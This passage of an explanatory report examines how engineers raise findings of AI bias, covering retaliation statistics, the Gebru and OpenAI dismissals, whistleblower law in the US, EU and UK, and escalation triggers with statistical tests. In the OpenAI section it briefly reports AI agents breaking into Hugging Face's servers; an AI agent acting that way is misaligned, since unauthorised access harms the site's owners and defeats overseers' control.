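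| What changed | The rules, before launch, with no test by the researchers | The threshold, for about a month |
| How it came out | Employees spoke to NBC | The Home Office published the tests, and journalists saw internal documents |

In both cases, the people who found the disparity reported it to someone who could act on it. More courage or a friendlier team would have made little difference to what happened next. The Instagram researchers probably learned that such reports are futile, so a later survey of the team might find silence caused by management's response.

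The drawbacks of acting were also much easier to see than the harm of doing nothing. Every police force could count the leads it lost, but a woman whose photo wrongly appears in a list of possible suspects may never find out, and women like her had no representative to complain when the NPCC lowered the threshold again.

Essex Police acted differently with another kind of facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by in real time. The force paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator audited it, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing was probably easier than changing the national threshold, because the pause affected only Essex's own cameras, while the threshold change affected every force.

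The public knows about the Instagram research because employees talked to reporters. Without the leaked police documents, the Home Office's own publication would have revealed the bias but not the month in which the police reduced it and then brought it back. Cases that come to light in this way are not a fair sample. A warning that ends up marked "being monitored" leaves little to leak, and a manager who fixes a model quickly doesn't make the news. The known cases show that people raise warnings that fail, but not whether this is more common than engineers staying silent.

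## Retaliation and the law's protection for concerns about bias

Warnings that become public are also a poor guide to what usually happens to the people who raise them. An engineer deciding whether to escalate the women's ratio of 0.70 has to guess how likely retaliation is, and the best-known cases are those that reached the newspapers, often because an employer had punished the person who raised the concern.

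### How often employers punish people who report

Beri and Baker found that 57% to 67% of the 30 whistleblowers they studied had faced retaliation. They give a range because they couldn't tell whether retaliation had occurred in three cases. Harassment was the most common form (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half of the whistleblowers but helped the careers of at least five.

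The researchers drew these 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases are therefore typical of those lists but not of people who report problems in general. The researchers say the sample includes only successful reports and favours famous ones.

Suppose 10,000 employees report a concern internally and employers retaliate against 500 of them, or 5%. Ten of those 500 cases become well known, along with five of the other 9,500. A researcher who studied all 15 well-known cases would find a retaliation rate of 67%, even though the true rate was 5%.

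Half of the whistleblowers in the real sample first reported internally, but most of them later reported outside their organizations. The published figures don't separate retaliation for the internal report from retaliation for the external one, so the 57% to 67% range doesn't measure the risk of reporting internally.

Surveys of ordinary employees don't depend on famous cases, but their results vary widely. In A. J. Brown's *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had been mistreated. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, found in 1992 and again in 2010 that about a third of those identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of compliance professionals, reported a US rate of 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020.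 Workplaces rarely change that quickly, so some of the rise may come from the survey itself. The Engprax poll's figure for British software engineers, 75%, is similarly high. All these figures rely on employees' own view of why something bad happened to them, and none is specific to bias in a model.

The engineer's guess about the risk of retaliation can change the outcome of the decision rule. Suppose that raising the finding always does the engineer 5 units of harm through awkwardness, and that retaliation would do 60 more. At a 25% risk, c is 5 + 0.25 × 60 = 20, as before, and the engineer stays silent because the left side is only 14. An engineer who used the 62% figure from the famous cases as the risk would put c at about 42. One who believed the risk was 5% would put c at 8 and speak.

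### Timnit Gebru and Google

The best-known departure connected with AI bias is Timnit Gebru's from Google. She and the company disagree about whether she was dismissed. In 2020 she was co-leading Google's ethical AI team and had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with colleagues inside and outside the company. The paper argued that language models trained on huge amounts of web text absorb prejudices from it, and that nobody can properly check so much text. Google, which already used a language model in its search engine, told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it.

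Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said on the company's behalf that the paper had gone to internal reviewers one day before its deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and had overlooked recent work on reducing bias and energy use. Gebru had set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone it had consulted about the paper, and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation and accepted it.

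Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. She had proposed to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, but Google ended her employment immediately. It cited an email in which she told a group of women colleagues and their allies that the company's diversity work was achieving nothing. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts her departure caused but did not say that Google had dismissed her.

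An outsider can't single out the paper as the cause, because the ultimatum and the email came within a few days of each other. The email probably had the stronger claim to legal protection, because a complaint about how an employer treats its women employees can count as opposing job discrimination. A research paper on the risks of a technology ordinarily doesn't allege that anyone has broken a law.

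In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. According to news reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also cited the handling of information when it dismissed three members of its safety team in autumn 2026. Their concerns were about controlling and monitoring advanced AI, not bias. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both sides. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

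Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research firm that OpenAI asked to investigate. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with two other critics of OpenAI, adds that Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.

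OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose details or link the dismissals to METR.

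The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Wang describes a different trigger from the other two, which could mean that OpenAI found three separate breaches or that it went looking for them. The remaining staff also have to guess the reason. The three wrote in a joint letter that communications about the dismissals were making employees "afraid to speak". That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because colleagues who don't know which rule the researchers broke can't be sure they are following it.

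One practical lesson from both companies is that an engineer who has found bias and copies the monitoring log to a personal account, or searches files out of curiosity, gives the employer a reason for dismissal unrelated to the finding. However, since 2016 the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This narrow protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to a friend at another company.

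### An engineer at a software vendor

Confidentiality matters more for bias than for many other kinds of wrongdoing. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues for whistleblower protection as a check on biased algorithms, partly because companies keep so many of them secret. It describes a 2018 complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. The women affected were hard to find because people don't know which advertisements they haven't been shown.

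Suppose the engineer in the running example works for a company that sells hiring software, and the 14,000 applications went to one of its customers. The engineer tells a manager that the model shortlists women at 0.70 times the rate for men. Nothing changes, so the engineer tells a regulator. The company then dismisses the engineer. Whether the dismissal is unlawful depends heavily on where the engineer works.

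| Law | Covers the report to the manager? | Covers the report to the regulator? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Whether the risk is catastrophic |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law |
| US Title VII | Probably | Probably | Whether the customer's hiring counts |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Would probably cover it | Would probably cover it | Reasonable belief in a breach of federal law |
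| EU whistleblower directive | Perhaps | Yes, if EU law in its scope applies | Which duties are in force, and the channel |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, for the right regulator | Reasonable belief, with a higher standard outside the company |
| UK Equality Act | Yes | Yes | Whether the engineer alleges discrimination |

### Two California laws

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, has banned retaliation against certain employees of the companies that develop them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the law's threshold as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Losing 240 places on a shortlist seriously harms the women concerned, but it isn't the kind of injury the law was written to cover.

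The law also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, a route that Sayidali and colleagues leave out. This route does little for engineers who find bias, because SB 53 contains no general ban on biased results. It applies only to developers of models trained with enormous computing power, and its protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A hiring vendor's engineer would probably not qualify on any of these grounds.

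SB 53 also protects reports only to certain recipients, including California's attorney general, federal authorities and managers, but not private evaluators such as METR. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator may have the employer's permission, but that permission isn't a legal right.

The older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is much more useful. It bans retaliation against an employee who reports information to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. The law applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, so the vendor can't argue that an engineer paid to monitor fairness was only doing routine work.

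Two court decisions also help this engineer. In *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), a state appeal court held that the section covers reports of wrongdoing by people other than the employer, so the engineer's report could be covered even if only the customer had discriminated. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew about the problem. An engineer therefore doesn't lose protection just because everyone, including the manager, has already seen the disparity in the log.

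The engineer would still have to point to a law that the model might have broken. That is fairly easy for a hiring model, because California's employment discrimination rules have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. It would be harder for a dictation app that misunderstands some accents more often than others. Engineers therefore tend to have the best legal protection when they work on products that affect jobs, credit or housing, where discrimination law is strongest.

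### Opposing job discrimination in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It also bans employers from punishing an employee who has "opposed any practice made an unlawful employment practice" by that law. An internal complaint can count as opposition. Courts generally protect an employee who was wrong about the law but reasonably believed the practice was unlawful. A selection-rate ratio well below four-fifths, based on thousands of applicants, is fairly good evidence that such a belief is reasonable.

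The law may not protect a vendor's engineer from retaliation for complaining about bias against another employer's applicants. The statute's words don't require the unlawful practice to be the engineer's own employer's, but some courts have read that requirement into them. In *Wimmer v. Suffolk County Police Department* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a police officer's retaliation claim because he had objected to colleagues' racism towards members of the public, not to an unlawful employment practice by his employer.

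Two years later, in *McMenemy v. City of Rochester*, the same court read the law more broadly. A firefighter said the city had denied him a promotion because he had investigated a sexual harassment complaint from a secretary who worked for his union. The court held that the law could protect him even though the city didn't employ the secretary. The engineer's position is closer to the firefighter's, since rejecting job applicants is an employment practice and harassing passers-by is not. But neither case involved software, and other courts don't have to follow this court's decision.

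The engineer might avoid the problem by showing that the vendor itself took part in the hiring. In 2024 a federal judge let applicants argue that Workday had acted as the agent of the employers using its tools. If a court found that this vendor had also acted as an employer's agent, the engineer would have opposed the vendor's own employment practice.

Some courts apply a "manager rule" to employees whose job is to handle discrimination complaints. These employees must step outside their normal role before their objections count as protected opposition. Other courts reject the rule, so a fairness engineer's report might be protected in one part of the country but not in another.

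Even a protected report may achieve little. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints based only on the unequal effect of a neutral practice. The statute still bans such practices, and rejected applicants can sue. But an engineer whose only evidence is the ratio would be reporting it to an agency that had decided not to pursue such cases, so a fix is less likely. A state agency might be a better choice.

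### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would make it less important whose applicants they are. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*, the bill covers reports of an "AI violation", which includes breaking federal law while building or deploying AI and failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

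Public debate has concentrated on the second part because many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers aren't illegal, but the first part is the one that would help someone reporting bias. If the engineer reasonably believed that using the model broke Title VII, the report would concern a breach of federal law during the deployment of AI, and the definition doesn't appear to require that the engineer's own employer be the one discriminating. Protection would also cover independent contractors, who do much of the fairness work in some companies.

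Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill would protect people who raise a matter in good faith, even if they can't prove that anyone broke the law. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, praise the bill for covering both internal and external reports. It would also stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to take such disputes to private arbitration.

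None of this is law yet. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so an engineer who reported bias that month could not rely on either proposal.

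Other federal AI bills have also moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three newer proposals for regulating the most advanced models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's protections would survive if Congress passed one.

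### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Equal treatment at work isn't on the list, although member states may add it. An engineer who reported that a hiring model disadvantaged women therefore couldn't count on the directive's protection unless they could connect the report to a listed area, for instance by arguing that the model processed personal data unfairly.

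Since August 2, 2026, the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, so the vendor must check its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This helps the vendor's engineer more than American law does, because the duty falls on the vendor and the engineer doesn't need to show that the customer did anything wrong.

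In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for hiring software until as late as December 2027. An engineer can report a potential breach as well as an actual one, but a complaint about a duty that doesn't yet apply is a weak basis for protection. If the rules are delayed, data protection law might still be the safer basis until they apply.

To be protected under the directive, the engineer must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. The engineer can go directly to a regulator without losing protection for skipping the manager. Talking to the manager first carries a risk, because the directive protects internal reports made through reporting channels. In Germany, for example, the law relies on designated reporting offices, and a remark to a line manager may not qualify.

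EU equality law can fill part of that gap. In *Hakelbracht* (2019), a Belgian shop manager recommended a pregnant woman for a job. The company refused to hire the woman because of her pregnancy, and the manager told the company that this was illegal and was later dismissed. The EU's Court of Justice held that protection from reprisals couldn't be limited to people who had acted as formal witnesses. The ruling helps employees who speak up informally for a rejected applicant, but it involved a company that had rejected the applicant itself, unlike the vendor in the example.

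### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law, but two existing statutes cover this case well. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker makes a protected disclosure by giving information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a wrong listed in the Act. These wrongs include a failure to comply with a legal obligation, whether by the employer or someone else. The engineer could therefore be protected when reporting the customer's discrimination to the vendor.

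The conditions for protection under the Act depend on who receives the report. A worker who tells their employer needs only the reasonable belief just described. A worker who reports to an official regulator, which the Act calls a "prescribed person", must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter is one for that regulator. For a complaint that a model processed applicants' data unfairly, the Information Commissioner's Office would be a sensible choice, but the financial regulator would not be, even if the evidence were strong.

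A vague remark may not qualify for protection even when the engineer makes it to the right person. In *Kilraine v. Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing the wrongdoing. "I'm worried about the fairness of the model" might well fail that test. The engineer would have a much better case after reporting the two selection rates, the number of applicants and the model's version.

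The Equality Act 2010 bans an employer from victimising somebody for alleging that the employer "or another person" has contravened the Act, which settles for Britain the question that American courts have left uncertain. An engineer in Britain who says that a customer's use of the model discriminates against women has made such an allegation, and needn't show that the vendor is the customer's agent. The allegation doesn't have to name the Act, and the engineer is protected even if it is false, unless it was made in bad faith.

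### Proving why it happened

Google and OpenAI both gave reasons for the departures other than punishing criticism. The vendor would do the same, perhaps by pointing to a missed deadline or to the way the engineer copied the log. The engineer could then lose even if the law covers the report, so the rules on burden of proof can matter more than the definition of a protected report.

California's rules favour employees more than any other American rules in force. Under section 1102.5, an engineer must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The vendor must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. If the dismissal comes within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation, though the vendor can rebut the presumption. Under Title VII, the engineer must prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the complaint.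 An engineer who had reported bias and had also missed two deadlines might therefore win under section 1102.5 but lose under Title VII.

Under the EU directive, once an employee shows that they made a protected report and later suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons. In Britain, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason for it. The Supreme Court decided in *Royal Mail v. Jhuti* (2019) that a company can't always avoid liability by showing that the person who dismissed the employee acted in good faith. In that case, a manager responded to an employee's disclosures by inventing claims of poor performance, and a second manager believed them and dismissed her. The court treated the disclosures as the real reason for the dismissal.

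These rules also give engineers a reason to report bias to a manager in writing. A dated message shows when California's 90 days began and that the vendor knew about the concern. A remark over lunch is harder to prove, and a log entry that no manager has read may not legally count as a report.

### When careful wording weakens protection

The wording most likely to get a concern a fair hearing at work can also weaken the engineer's legal protection. An engineer who writes "The ratio is 0.70, I don't know why, do we pause the model?" accuses nobody. But most of these laws protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach, and the vendor's lawyers could argue that the engineer had expressed no such belief.

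The engineer can make the legal concern plain without claiming certainty. After the figures, they might write, for example, "I think this may be unlawful sex discrimination, and I'd like someone to check." This keeps the measurement separate from the allegation, but it also makes the message more confrontational, which could raise the chance of an angry reply.

Weak evidence makes the problem worse. The model shortlisted 16 of the 120 women over 50, which gives the engineer good reason to ask for a check but doesn't rule out that it shortlists them at the same rate as the men. The EU directive is more likely to protect such a report because it covers reasonable suspicions. In California, the vendor could argue that a result compatible with chance gave the engineer no reasonable cause to believe that anyone had broken the law. The engineer could reply that the same model treats women in general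 worse than men, but might have to make that argument after losing their job.

### What a legal remedy is worth beforehand

Compensation arrives long after the dismissal, if at all. In the decision rule with a 25% risk of retaliation and a loss of 60, suppose the law gives a dismissed engineer a 40% chance of recovering 40. The expected loss from retaliation falls from 60 to 44, and c falls from 20 to 5 + 0.25 × 44 = 16. This is still more than the 14 on the left side of the rule, so the engineer stays silent. A law that provided no compensation but halved the risk of retaliation would lower c to 12.5, and the engineer would speak.

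On these invented numbers, deterring employers does more than compensating employees. Beri and Baker recommend a ban on retaliation that officials would ideally enforce without waiting for a victim to sue. AIWI, an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers, makes a related criticism of the federal bill, under which a company would pay only what it owed the whistleblower in remedies. AIWI wants separate civil penalties for the retaliation itself.

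Beri and Baker also recommend anonymous reporting and financial rewards. An engineer would find it hard to stay anonymous in this case, because the log records who found the disparity and few others would know the figure. Of the four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it. Rewards would add to the benefit of speaking up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, but in financial year 2024 it received about 25,000 tips and made awards to 47 people. A reward also depends on a regulator imposing a large penalty, so an engineer who got the model fixed by telling a manager would not receive one.

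## Rules that trigger escalation

Legal protection matters once an engineer has decided to speak, but many findings never get that far. A company can remove most of that decision with a trigger, a rule set in advance that requires escalation when a stated condition is met. Many hospitals, for example, require nurses to call a doctor once a patient's pulse or breathing passes a set rate. A nurse can make that call without criticising anyone or knowing what is wrong with the patient.

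### The five parts of a trigger

| Part | In the hiring company | Reason for silence it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Measured condition | Women's selection rate is under 0.80 times men's | Doubt about whether the finding is solid enough to mention |
| Named recipient | The head of product, or a named deputy | Each engineer leaving it to the others |
| Deadline | Five working days | Waiting for more data while the ticket sinks down the backlog |
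| Written decision | Continue, change or pause, with reasons and a signature | The belief that speaking changes nothing |
| Default | Rejection letters wait until someone decides | Managers who never reply |

A trigger also makes speaking up less personal. If the message goes out because the ratio fell below 0.80, and not because the engineer chose to complain, the personal downside in the decision rule might halve from 20 to 10, which is low enough for the engineer to speak. Silence also becomes riskier, since it breaks a rule. The monitoring software could send the message itself, with the counts attached, so that no manager can shorten it to "some variation, being monitored" on the way up.

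If a rule doesn't set a default action for when nobody responds by the deadline, its trigger may produce only one more unanswered message. Switching the model off would leave recruiters to read all 14,000 applications, which would take about 1,170 hours at five minutes each, and managers would fight any rule that threatened that much work. Holding back the rejection letters is much less disruptive, because the company can still interview the people on the shortlist. It also keeps the rejected women in contention for any job the company hasn't filled. The company could switch the model off only after a second missed deadline.

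Whoever receives an escalation needs the power to pause the model without asking anyone else. If the rule lets them waive it, it also needs to limit waivers, or these could become routine, as they did with NASA's constraint on shuttle launches. For example, a waiver could expire after one batch, and the next one could need a more senior signature.

### Two levels for the hiring model

One threshold can't serve both for asking a question and for withdrawing a model, since the second needs much better evidence. The hiring company could write its rule in two levels:

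1. Check. If a group's selection rate is below 0.80 times the men's rate, two recruiters must re-read a sample of rejected applications within ten working days, without seeing names or scores.
2. Decision. If the 95% interval for that ratio also excludes 1, which would be parity, the head of product must decide within five working days whether the company keeps using the model.

For women as a whole, the ratio is 0.70 and the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.76, so the company must both run a check and make a decision. For the 120 women over 50, the ratio is 0.67 and the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.05, so the company only has to run a check.

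The second level applies only to ratios that have already failed the first, because in a very large sample the interval excludes parity even when the gap is trivial. If 20% of 100,000 men and 19.4% of 40,000 women are shortlisted, the ratio is 0.97 and the interval runs from 0.95 to 0.99. Few directors would want to be asked for a decision about a gap that small.

A fixed ratio can also miss a serious gap. At a ratio of 0.81, the company would shortlist 152 fewer women per batch than it would at the men's rate, and the rule would not trigger escalation. Adding a limit on the number of lost places, say 100 per batch, would catch this.

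The head of product may find a good reason for a disparity and keep the model running, but has to write the reason down and sign it. The rule doesn't determine whether the disparity is bias.

### Twenty tests and one false alarm

Suppose the company tests 20 groups every month, the model treats them all alike, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm. On average, one test a month will raise a false alarm (20 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

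1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The 64% is only a guide because real groups overlap. Women over 50, for example, also count as women. The average is one a month whether or not the groups overlap.

Repeatedly testing a growing sample also increases the risk of a false alarm. A team that tests after each of ten equal batches and escalates at the first significant result has a risk of about 19% instead of 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the 20 tests, so each must meet a level of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but more real gaps go undetected. Data on 257 women over 50 give an 80% chance of detecting their gap at the usual level, but only a 34% chance at the stricter one. Raising that to 80% would take data on about 500 women. At 120 applicants a quarter, the company would wait more than a year instead of about six months.

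The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is less strict. It limits the average share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The analyst sorts the 20 p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone) from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.0050, the third with 0.0075 and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags that group and every group before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The company would flag five groups with no correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni.

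A company can also wait for a second significant result on fresh data, which cuts the risk of a false alarm from 5% per test to 0.25% or less. But if each test has an 80% chance of catching a real gap, requiring both will catch only 64% of real gaps, and the women in the running example lose another 240 places during the wait. Testing fewer groups also reduces false alarms, but a company that compares only men with women can't tell how the model treats women over 50.

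These corrections belong at the second level, where a mistake could take a sound model out of use. False alarms at the first level are tolerable. In a group of 120 with a true rate of 20%, the ratio falls below 0.80 by chance about 15% of the time. Twenty such groups would trigger about three needless checks a quarter, taking roughly 50 hours of recruiters' time. But the ratio would catch about three-quarters of groups whose true ratio was 0.70, while the interval would catch little more than a third. The result for women as a whole would hold under any of the corrections.

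### Stopping a production line

Toyota's assembly lines have had an escalation rule for decades. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord or, in some newer plants, presses a button, which turns on a light to call a team leader over. If the leader can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point on the line, the line stops. Stopping is the default, so the team leader has to act to keep the line moving.

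Workers at Toyota's Kentucky factory each pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and about one of those pulls stopped the line, according to Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study. Pulling the cord is an ordinary request for help, which probably explains why workers do it so often.

The best evidence that the approach works outside Japan comes from a California factory that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors from 1984, mostly with workers from a GM plant that had closed on the same site. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported 45 assembly defects per 100 cars there, the same as at a Toyota plant in Japan, compared with 130 at a GM plant in Massachusetts. But Toyota introduced new training, teamwork and job security along with the cord, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the cord.

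An engineer might have a limited version of the worker's power, such as the right to pause a hiring model for 24 hours while the head of product considers the figures. Applications can usually wait a day, but an engineer couldn't safely have the same power over a model that routes ambulances.

Software companies already use triggers for crashes. They grade incidents by severity, and each grade determines who must respond and how fast. In its published rules, PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, tells staff who are unsure between two grades to choose the higher one and discuss the choice afterwards. That rule would have helped at General Motors, where engineers filed stalling cars under "customer convenience". Alerting software can also pass an unanswered alert to the next person after a set number of minutes. Severity grades usually depend on outages and lost customers, so a biased model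 that never crashes may not get one. A company could fix that by adding a rule that makes any ratio under 0.80 a severity-two incident. Most of the evidence for severity grades comes from companies describing their own practice, which shows that engineers can work this way but not how many problems it prevents.

### Independent challenge in banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes a different safeguard called "effective challenge". Someone other than the model's builders has to question the model. The challengers need enough expertise to criticise it and enough independence to be objective. They also need the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", and many ethics teams lack that standing.

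Under the guidance, a bank may need to adjust or rebuild a model whose results persistently fall outside the limits the bank has set. But the guidance sets no deadline or default action, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act on breaches of law or unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so unfairness to loan applicants presumably counts only as far as it could cost the bank money. The Federal Reserve cites fifteen years of supervisory experience but gives no figures on how often people who challenge a model get it changed.

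### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act contains a trigger that the company can't write for itself. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, must report serious incidents to the authority that supervises such products in the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, and also breaches of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page sets these limits:

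| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days after the company becomes aware |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It can send an incomplete report first, which removes one excuse for delay. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 73 doesn't specify whether an engineer's log entry makes the company "aware", so lawyers could argue about when the 15-day reporting period began.

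If the hiring vendor's customer discovers the problem, the customer must tell the vendor. If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the customer, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a guide to the draft guidance by the law firm Freshfields.

The condition is harder for an engineer to apply than a ratio such as 0.70, because whether an obligation has been breached is a legal conclusion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act- Incident Reporting* (2025) would narrow the condition further, to breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. One example is a recruitment system that "excludes candidates based on ethnicity or gender". A model that shortlists 14% of women and 20% of men doesn't exclude women outright, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't match the example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The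 AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that the final guidance, originally due in August 2025, was still unpublished after the Act's 2026 amendments.

The provider must also investigate and correct the problem, but it must tell the authority before making changes to the system that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, changed log files and overwritten training data among these changes. An engineer who retrains the model to fix the problem without telling anyone could therefore put the company in breach.

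Article 73's reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but it has almost nothing to apply to until the rules for classifying a system as high-risk take effect. For hiring software, those rules apply from December 2, 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay for high-risk systems, which became law in July. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated text of the Act's timetable, shows that the delay covers only three sections of another chapter, which contain the classification rules. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2, 2027 as the date the reporting duty begins for this kind of system.

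Even then, the Act may not cover many models already in use. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, it covers a high-risk system that was on the market before that date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This could give a vendor a reason to leave an old hiring model unchanged. The amendments also send some reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority, for example when one company built both the hiring tool and the general-purpose AI model underneath it.

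### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter tested a model for bias before releasing it, found none, and removed the model from its phone apps about three years later, after users had complained. From 2018 the model predicted which point in a large photo people would look at first, and the software cropped the preview around that point. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff had tested the model by putting two faces side by side and recording which one it chose. They ran 200 trials for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people.

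In September 2020 a graduate student noticed that a Twitter image preview had cut out a Black colleague's face. A programmer then posted pictures of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell together, and the previews left out Obama, the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020) reported. Twitter replied that its tests had found no evidence of bias but that it had "more analysis to do", according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). On October 1 Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

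In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) repeated the test inside the company with 10,000 random pairs for each comparison. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarised the results as distances from a 50–50 split. The last column here shows the less favoured group's share divided by the other group's.

| Comparison | Share for the favoured group | Ratio |
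|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% for women | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54% for white people | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | 57% for white women | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | 52% for white men | 0.92 |

The first test was probably too small to detect what users had noticed. If the true split was 54–46, 200 trials had about a 20% chance of giving a significant result, and about 1,200 trials would have raised that to 80%. Twitter could have generated another thousand pairs by computer, whereas the hiring company has to wait for more women over 50 to apply. A trigger attached to the original test would most likely not have fired, so a rule needs to specify both the threshold and the smallest gap the test must be able to detect.

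A threshold of 0.80 would also have missed the overall gap between white and Black people, even with perfect data. It would have caught the gap between white and Black women only if someone had compared women separately.

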